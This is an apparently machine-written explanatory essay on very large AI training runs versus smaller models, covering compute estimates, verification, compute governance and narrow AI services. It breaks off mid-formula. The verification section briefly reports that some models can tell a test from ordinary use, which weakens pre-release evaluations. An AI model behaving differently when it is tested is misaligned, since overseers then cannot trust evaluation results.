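# Very large AI training runs and smaller models: costs, capability, testing and control

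## What large and small mean, and what can be verified

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to build chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents. For most of the past decade, developers made the models more capable chiefly by using more computation to train them, until only a few companies could pay for the largest training runs. Smaller, cheaper models have followed some months behind. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the large runs are worth what they cost, and about whether smaller systems would be easier to test, check and govern. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "small" can refer to several quantities and "verified" can mean several things.

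### From text to a working model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit in a layered network acts on the units in the next layer. A model usually has billions of them, and they are set by training rather than by hand. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and feeds them through the network. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

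The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, splits this work into stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months and, for the leading models, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes the base model, partly with smaller sets of chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs, such as a correct solution to a maths problem, and penalises bad ones. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

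According to the same report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at inference, and less from making models bigger. Many current models use that extra computation to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

### Counting the operations

Engineers count training effort in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total for a run is its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most people still use:

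training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and on the output of each unit. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the same count. Inference has no backward pass, so running a model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token.

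The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Attention needs more compute as the text gets longer, but it typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total compute for the models in the GPT-3 paper. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. That is close enough for nearly any purpose, because the quantities people compare often differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

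Training compute gets this much attention because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its parameters, training tokens or training compute. In the curves Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the error falls smoothly but slowly, and doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5 percent.

Recent frontier models (the most capable of their time) take around 10^26 FLOP to train. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A "very large training run" in 2026 means one of roughly this size or more.

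### One small model and one that is harder to place

Two Chinese models show how much the measures of size can differ. Neither is new, but their developers published the numbers, which most frontier developers no longer do.

Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has about 8 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the training text as about 36 trillion tokens, or some 4,500 per parameter. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

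DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Much of its network consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small scoring function selects a few of them to process each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), only 37 billion parameters are used for any one token. The rest do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula for training compute should use 37 billion. Erben and colleagues give this rule, as does Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

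| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 relative to Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in total | 8 billion | 671 billion | 84 times |
| Parameters active on each token | 8 billion | 37 billion | 4.6 times |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 0.4 times |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 times |
| Memory for the parameters, at two bytes each | 16 GB | about 1,340 GB | 84 times |

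Whether DeepSeek-V3 counts as a small model depends on the measure. For someone who wants to run it at home, it is clearly large, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all 671 billion parameters have to sit in memory. The download files for Qwen3-8B total 16.4 GB and fit on a good consumer graphics card. For a company that pays for answers by the token, DeepSeek-V3 is mid-sized, since it needs between four and five times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-8B. For a regulator who counts training compute, the two models are close together and both far below the frontier. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 150 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and almost 300 times that used for Qwen3-8B.

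One can also check the DeepSeek figure by estimating compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. Erben and colleagues put the peak of the closely related H100 near 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in the faster 8-bit format, which DeepSeek used for part of the work. The chips therefore ran at between a sixth and a third of their peak speed. Training runs typically reach 20 to 60 percent, so this is on the low side but plausible, and the reported tokens, parameters and chip-hours are consistent with one another.

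### What the count leaves out

Deciding what to count is harder. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, in this case one from its R1 series. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that DeepSeek's published cost of under $6 million leaves out the teacher's training. They want developers to count everything a project spends, including on teachers and abandoned attempts. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that goes directly into the final model's parameters, with a few additions, and would leave out abandoned attempts. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small models, uses a third convention. Its appendix adds the computation the teacher used to score the student's training text, at two operations per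 teacher parameter per token, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

The choice of what to count can change the answer a lot. Ostrovsky reports estimates for three AI companies in which final training runs made up less than a quarter of the spending on research computation. It seems best to choose the count that fits the question. An estimate of what it takes to reach a level of capability from nothing should include the teacher and the failures. The narrow count is right for estimating what it takes once a suitable teacher exists, which is what matters for how fast capability spreads.

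Measuring models by size also misses improvements that take little compute. Post-training took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, less than 0.2 percent, but turned a base model into a usable assistant.

Training compute figures are much less certain for the largest models, so comparing a small open model with the current frontier usually means comparing a reliable figure with a rough one. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on computation at inference. Its least certain category of estimate allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction.

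### Three things people call verification

The first is showing that a system behaves as required. The strictest way is a mathematical proof that covers every possible input, but in practice, showing this nearly always means running tests, which cover only the inputs the testers thought of. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, several developers tested in 2025 whether their new models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They could not rule it out, and released the models with additional safeguards. The developers couldn't establish the required property even though it was clear enough and they had full access to their own systems. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in real use. Some models can now tell a test from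 ordinary use, which makes the gap harder to close.

Verification can also mean showing that someone else can repeat a reported result or a training run. Anyone with suitable hardware can put the same benchmark questions to Qwen3-8B and compare the score with the published one, because Qwen published the model's parameters. Repeating the training run would require the same 36 trillion tokens, which Qwen has not released, as well as the training code and a great many chip-hours. Getting the same score rules out a mistaken or invented result. But if the benchmark questions leaked into the training data, a known fault of many common tests, even a repeatable score is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

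Diplomats and lawyers usually use "verification" in a third sense, to mean showing that a developer or a state keeps a rule. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes this as demonstrating to one actor that another is complying with rules both have agreed to. If several states agreed to limit training compute, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared training runs took place as described and that nobody had run others in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks with separate tools. According to the Oxford paper, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special equipment.

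A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, for example, DeepSeek-V3 would be well within the rule at 3.3 × 10^24, and an inspector with access to the chip records could in principle confirm it. The same model fails the second kind of check, at least for its training run, because DeepSeek published the parameters but not the 14.8 trillion tokens an outsider would need to repeat the training. The inspector's finding would not settle the first kind of check. Baker and colleagues concede that, under their own proposals, solid evidence that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train would still leave open whether the limit deals with the danger that prompted it.

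The statement that "smaller systems are easier to verify" combines three claims, and some may be true while others are false. A smaller model needs less hardware to rerun, which makes it easier to repeat results. Whether it is also easier to show that a smaller model behaves well is an open question. Small size may even make a training run harder to detect, since a modest run is easier to hide than one that fills a data centre.

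### Control

Control here means the ability of people and institutions to limit how anyone builds and uses a system. This is broader than the "loss of control" that safety researchers worry about, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and nobody has a clear way to regain control. A government can limit development by restricting chip sales, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can limit use by watching for abuse, closing accounts, or withdrawing the model.

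Developers give up much of their control over a model when they release its weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Having their own copies also lets outsiders check a model's benchmark scores without the developer's permission, as they can with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B.

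## The case for very large training runs

Defenders of very large training runs argue that a model's capability rises predictably with the computation used to train it, and that some valuable results come first, or only, from the most capable models. A developer pays for training once, and the model can then serve millions of people and help train cheaper models. Defenders also think the largest runs are the easiest to oversee, because they need large, conspicuous clusters of chips.

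### More computation, better models

Much of the case for very large training runs goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

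Sutton's explanation is that the available computation looks fixed over the few years of a research project, so building in knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, he argues, computation becomes far cheaper, and the hand-built parts make the extra computation harder to use.

Sutton's argument doesn't by itself justify an enormous training run, because it rests on the falling price of computation, and a developer could wait for the price to fall. Developers have not waited. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training compute of notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of about 40 to 90 over 13 years. Most of the remaining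 growth seems to have come from buying more chips. The case for very large runs therefore also has to show that getting the results sooner is worth paying for.

Scaling laws are the main support for the claim that the results of larger training runs are predictable, since they let a developer estimate what a bigger run will achieve before paying for it. But they predict only a model's average error. The claim is less accurate for specific skills because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, performance on a particular task can improve suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps are partly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, such as giving no credit for a nearly correct answer in maths. Others reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters in practice, and that it is hard to know in advance which smoother measure to watch.

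Developers act as if they believe the claim. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote in its October 2026 share prospectus that its ability to build and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI that helps to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A prospectus is good evidence of what a company is betting on, but it is weaker evidence that the bet is sound and no evidence that the bet is good for anyone else.

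Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who led the lab Cohere for AI, thinks the returns on added compute have become poor. The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, reported a talk in May 2025 in which she said that doubling a model's compute now raises its performance by "a measly two percentage points".

One reply is that scaling laws implied diminishing returns from the start. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the error by about 5 percent, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, cut it by only about 40 percent. The other reply is that a couple of percentage points in per-step accuracy can matter a great deal on long tasks. If an AI agent gets each step of a hundred-step job right 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish without a mistake about 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will do so about 37 percent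 of the time.

The second reply seems right, but it applies equally to improvements that cost little. The recent shift towards post-training and longer reasoning at inference fits Sutton's essay well, since the two methods he recommends are learning and search. But the shift also weakens the case for putting ever more computation into pre-training.

### Results that arrive first at the frontier

Two mathematical results from November 2026 are examples of what defenders of large runs have in mind. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a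 computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an n × n grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that some terms of the determinant have minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows as a polynomial in n. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that Anthropic proved the permanent needs at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant in the exponent, and that OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial, because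 a polynomial grows only as exp(k log n) for some fixed k.

An internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof of VP≠VNP, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (张, 2026). In the same report, Cambridge researcher Tom Gur judges that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

The VP versus VNP proofs are good evidence that frontier models reach some results first. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and the first two proofs came within hours of each other from two of the few companies that can pay for the largest runs. This evidence doesn't show how much training compute contributed, because the companies also have unusually good researchers and a lot of compute for inference. It also doesn't rule out that a smaller model could have found a proof a year later.

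A year's delay in proving a theorem would do fairly little harm. Getting results sooner is a stronger argument for large runs when months matter, for instance in finding a flaw in widely used software before an attacker does. The proofs also illustrate how the benefits of a large run can spread. Anyone can use a published proof without owning or renting a large model, and if the proof is written in Lean, they don't have to trust the model either.

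### Paying once and using the model many times

The economic argument is that training is a fixed cost, so its share of the total falls as the model is used more. A token takes about three times as much computation in training as at inference, so inference matches the training compute once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 44 trillion. If users put ten times that many through it, training accounts for one eleventh of the total computation.

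Large providers probably passed this point long ago. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference accounted for 60 percent of the energy Google spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and about 90 percent of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business. They also note that one copy of a frontier model might need only a few dozen chips, so a developer could run many copies on the hardware that trained it.

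Spreading the cost in this way has a limit, because inference compute grows with the number of active parameters. The more people use a model, the more its owner saves by making it smaller. Defenders of large runs answer that a developer can distil the large model into smaller ones that handle everyday requests on hardware too limited to train the original.

If distillation works well, the company that paid to train the large teacher model may not get much of the benefit, because customers will often choose the cheap student model, which a competitor may be selling. Large runs could therefore benefit society even when they are a poor investment for the company making them.

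### Why a few huge runs might be easier to oversee

The argument about oversight, that the most powerful systems may be easier to govern, is more surprising. Its fullest statement is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several OpenAI staff. Using their own judgement, they rate the finished model and the things a developer needs to make it on four properties that would help a government control them.

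| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large computing clusters are detectable because they take up a lot of space, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, but this would be expensive. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, since most large data centres mainly do things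 other than AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can identify AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested this against a customer who is trying to disguise the training.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Two people also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed. Model weights are also easy to copy, and a thief needs far less hardware to run a stolen model than its developer needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate the development of frontier models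 as well as their use, because a government can withhold chips before training but may never find every copy of the weights once they are circulating.

Compute is also easy to measure, because an inspector can calculate a cluster's capacity from the number of chips and their speed. If each H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second and reaches 30 percent of it, the 20,000-chip cluster would need about six and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. It would match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in under a week. A regulator who knows about such a cluster therefore has months to notice a frontier run but only days to notice a modest one.

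Finally, very few companies can make the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia has had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. New competitors would need many years and billions of dollars, so a government that can influence a few firms can influence the global supply. But using that influence tends to weaken it, because a country cut off from chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Ansari argues that the period when concentration makes hardware controls practical is already ending.

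Sastry and colleagues accept that better algorithms and cheaper chips make any given level of capability steadily easier to reach, so regulators gradually lose the ability to control models as capable as last year's frontier model. But they argue that as long as more computation keeps producing better models, new capabilities will appear first among a few developers whom a government can identify, and society will have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. This part of the argument depends on continued returns to scale. Without them, the leading developers would lose their distinctive need for huge clusters, and regulators would lose their early warning of new capabilities.

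### Concentrated power

If only a few companies can build the most capable models, those companies may become very powerful, and a few people can hold much of the control over them. At Anthropic, for example, a single special share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders will carry 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support.

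Sastry and colleagues warn that government control over compute could invite surveillance, help an authoritarian state entrench itself, or let large companies turn the rules against their competitors. They propose limiting controls to industrial-scale AI computing, which would leave nearly everyone unaffected. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They would also reserve controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, review the rules at least once a year, and add judicial review and whistleblower protections.

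These safeguards mainly address abuse by the state. On the power of the companies, a defender can say that the cost of frontier training would keep the number of developers small even without regulation, and that oversight at least puts a check on them. That is a reasonable answer to someone who dislikes the oversight, but it is much less persuasive to someone who objects to the large runs themselves, since their cost is what keeps other developers out.

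The regulator also risks becoming dependent on the companies it regulates. According to Ansari, the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and none has set up an independent technical way to check the figures. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers report too, which would give the regulator a second source. But the providers have their own stake in the developers' business. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of Anthropic, and that Anthropic now plans to lease data centres of its own.

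Readings from meters built into the chips would be harder to falsify. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against anyone determined to cheat. He cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

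## The case for smaller systems

Most people who argue for smaller systems claim that few tasks need a frontier model, though they don't deny that scale helps. They also claim that a cheaper model chosen for its task is easier to check and repair, uses less energy, and leaves its users less dependent on a few suppliers. Some safety researchers make a different argument, often confused with this one, for systems that can do only one kind of task. They care less about how many parameters those systems have.

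### Choosing a model to fit the task

Some researchers were already arguing that their field overvalued size before ChatGPT was released. *Green AI* (2019) called for research to give more credit for efficiency, but accepted that spending more on a model still improved it, with diminishing returns. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) goes further, disputing both that scale is what drives better performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model.

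The best evidence for smaller systems comes from ordinary applied work. When researchers tried to predict how epilepsy patients would fare after surgery, logistic regression, a simple statistical method that runs on any laptop, did as well as deep learning. A prominent study of electronic health records reported good results from deep learning, but its appendices showed that logistic regression did equally well. For the tables of data that businesses typically keep, methods built from decision trees predict better than neural networks and train faster. One robot that can serve dishes and do other household jobs uses a vision network with 11 million parameters, about 700 times fewer than Qwen3-8B. Staff at the travel company Booking.com found that, beyond a certain point, making a model more accurate did not make it more valuable to the business.

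Varoquaux and colleagues also plot performance against model size for several kinds of task, and the curves flatten. Models of about 1 GB do well at outlining organs in medical scans, and 0.7 GB is enough for detecting objects in photographs. For language models the curve flattens at around 20 GB, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a 2023 leaderboard of open models, and scores on a fixed test have to level off as they approach the maximum. It is also of little use for judging how size affects the most difficult work AI can do, such as the VP versus VNP proofs.

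The paper argues convincingly that many useful applications don't need scale, but its case that scaling no longer brings benefits is weak. Most of its proposals depend only on the first claim. It recommends that researchers compare every large model with a simple baseline and report energy and memory use, and that reviewers stop demanding experiments that cost more than those already in a paper. It cites a reviewer who wondered whether a paper's problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws a similarly moderate conclusion from this work, that scaling should be neither the default nor opposed on principle.

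### Small models inside software agents

Language is harder for small models than tables or photographs. Still, Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models can handle much of the language work in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps and call on other software along the way. Most of an agent's requests to its model are repetitive, such as filling in the fields of a command to another program. The agent's instructions already limit a general model to a tiny part of what it can do, so a small model trained for that part should work as well.

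"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user's agent. In 2025 that covered most models under 10 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B but not the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

Some small models have matched or beaten larger ones on specific tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and coding while running about 15 times faster. Both the large and small models in these comparisons are now old.

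The code around an agent usually requires answers in one exact format, and a developer can train a small model to produce only that format. Retraining a small model takes a few chip-hours, so a developer can fix a fault overnight. Running a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times as much as running one with 7 billion, mostly because it has 10 to 25 times as many parameters.

Belcak and colleagues describe how to switch an agent from a large model to small ones. The developer logs the agent's requests and the large model's answers, removes private data, and groups the requests into recurring tasks. For each task, the developer picks a small model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 10,000 to 100,000 of the logged examples. The developer repeats the process as new data comes in.

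The authors looked at three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 60 percent of the requests in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs through the screen. These figures are judgements, since the authors did not swap the models and measure the results.

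If a small model can handle 60 percent of requests at one-twentieth of the large model's cost, and all requests cost the same on the large model, the developer's bill falls by 57 percent. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the requests that still need the large model are likely to be the long and difficult ones. Some developers' costs could even rise, because a specialised model may sit idle much of the day, while a big provider can keep its chips busy by serving many customers. Belcak and colleagues concede that it is not yet clear how much this matters.

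The researchers' argument doesn't conflict with the interests of their employer, Nvidia, which sells chips. Small models run on Nvidia hardware too, and cheaper agents could mean more of them. The paper recommends several Nvidia models and software products. The researchers say they hope lower costs will speed the spread of agents, and that the views are their own. The reasoning about repetitive requests doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the cost comparisons and replacement estimates would be more convincing from someone without a stake.

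### Who can run and inspect a model

Varoquaux and colleagues are at least as concerned with who controls AI as with how well it performs. An H100 chip costs up to $40,000, so most developers rent computing power from cloud providers. AI startups spend as much as 80 to 90 percent of their early funding on these providers. Some of that money came from the providers themselves. Three large cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised in 2023. Varoquaux and colleagues also point out that the public had no say in OpenAI's 2024 decision to soften its ban on military uses.

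Someone who runs a small open-weight model on their own machine can keep the same version for as long as they like, whatever the supplier does to its prices or terms, and can retrain it when it goes wrong. But they often still depend on large companies. Many of the small models that Belcak and colleagues recommend come from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce, and most of the chips still come from Nvidia.

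Varoquaux and colleagues say that training datasets have grown too large for anyone to document or audit. One example is LAION, a family of datasets with billions of captioned images, in which a researcher found child sexual abuse material. Developers have trained dozens of image generators on versions of it. A smaller, better-documented dataset would help an auditor, but choosing a model with fewer parameters doesn't provide one. Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as many tokens as the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and outsiders can inspect neither dataset.

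Specialised models use less energy per query than general-purpose ones, but total energy use may still rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Greater efficiency makes a technology cheaper to use, and people may then use so much more of it that total consumption goes up. Varoquaux and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition model that started the current era of deep learning. Its developers showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and the field responded by using far more graphics chips. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) also addresses this problem. Smaller models save energy on a given amount of work, but they reduce total energy use only if the extra work people give them doesn't cancel out the savings.

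### Systems that can do only one thing

The safety argument goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). At the time, many researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler proposed that a large collection of separate services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, could provide the same range of abilities. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources and time.

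Drexler gives several reasons to expect such services to be safer. A developer who builds a stable product for one purpose can test it extensively before release. Abilities far from the task will be "reliably absent", so a vision system will not be able to prove theorems. Making the system more efficient at its task strengthens this limit, because unneeded abilities take up memory and computing time. Overseers can also watch which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production might reasonably use a food delivery service, but a request to a service that synthesises nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

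Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, bases a policy on a similar idea. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to cap the compute used to train and run AI, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. Narrow or weaker systems would face lighter rules. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he asks that autonomous systems come with guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields, where engineers give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He argues that people would lose little under these limits, citing examples such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

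Drexler's argument now fits some specialised systems better than others, because developers have changed how they build them. In 2019 he could assume that a translation system would be unable to steer a vehicle. Today developers often fine-tune a general language model for one job, as Belcak and colleagues recommend, and the result keeps many of the general model's other abilities. The ability to write a phishing email is "reliably absent" from AlphaFold, but it would not be from a customer-service bot built on Qwen3-8B.

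### Small and narrow are different properties

Qwen3-8B is small but general-purpose. It can chat, write code, translate and solve maths problems, and it accepts any text as input. Aguirre counts small language models among the least worrying kinds of AI, but only because they are weak.

Drexler's main example of a safe service, a translation system, is narrow but not small. Its task is bounded because it takes in text and produces text, but he expects the best one to draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and much else. Similarly, Aguirre says that fairly small systems can drive fairly reliably, but that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world.

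The difference between a small model and a narrow one matters most for testing. Testers can compare AlphaFold's predictions with protein structures measured in laboratories. Testers of Qwen3-8B face almost the same range of requests as testers of a frontier model, although the smaller model can do less harm with many of them. Small size makes a model cheaper to run and copy, but narrowness shortens the list of behaviours to check. Neither makes a system harmless, and Aguirre himself compares a tool to a chainsaw.

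### Objections

Many small models are distilled, meaning they are trained on the outputs of larger ones. Belcak and colleagues include a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the far larger DeepSeek-R1 among their examples, and their recipe suggests distillation as an option. Defenders of large runs can fairly reply that these small models depend on the spending their advocates criticise. This barely weakens the claim that most everyday work should go to small models, since a developer has to train the large model only once, and logistic regression doesn't need one. It is a bigger problem for Aguirre, because his compute cap would also limit how good the large models could become. He expects companies under the cap to focus on improving smaller models, and he cites distilled models as a sign that this is already happening.

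Small models may also fail more often on unusual inputs. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) describe a model trained mostly on medical literature from North American hospitals, which could make mistakes when used in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that fine-tuning can't fully correct such a mismatch. Large models have this problem too, and Frazier and Reddie think the fit between training data and use matters more than size. But a large general model has usually been trained on a wider range of text, so fewer inputs are unlike its training data.

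The usual answer is to send difficult cases to a large model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, makes small models the default but reserves large ones for the hardest reasoning and for safety-critical judgement. This works only if the system can detect that a case is difficult, and a small model may give a wrong answer with full confidence. The case made by Varoquaux and colleagues therefore depends on research into how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which they want the field to value more.

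A thousand small systems may be harder to audit than one large one. Frazier and Reddie point out that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, so an auditor can't skip the small ones. Auditors also have to check combinations. Drexler himself warns that services that are safe separately could behave in unexpected and risky ways together, and a thousand services make almost half a million possible pairs.

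One large model with a thousand uses needs checking in each of them, just as a thousand small models would. A hospital has to know how a model performs on its own patients, whether the model has 8 billion parameters or a trillion. But some tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, need doing only once if a single company controls the model. If a thousand owners each modified their own model, each would have to repeat those tests, and many would have neither the staff nor the expertise.

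## The case that cheap capability is harder to control

Anyone can download a small model, run it and retrain it. Advocates of small systems like this, but it worries some researchers in AI governance. They argue that if a model can help its user attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus, the number of people who can run it matters more than the size of its training run, and every gain in efficiency raises that number. A government can monitor a few hundred large data centres, but not every gaming computer. The concern is about dangerous abilities that need a data centre at first and very little hardware later, not about small models that do tasks like sorting invoices.

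### What a tenfold gain in efficiency does

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the argument its basic model. They write a trained model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

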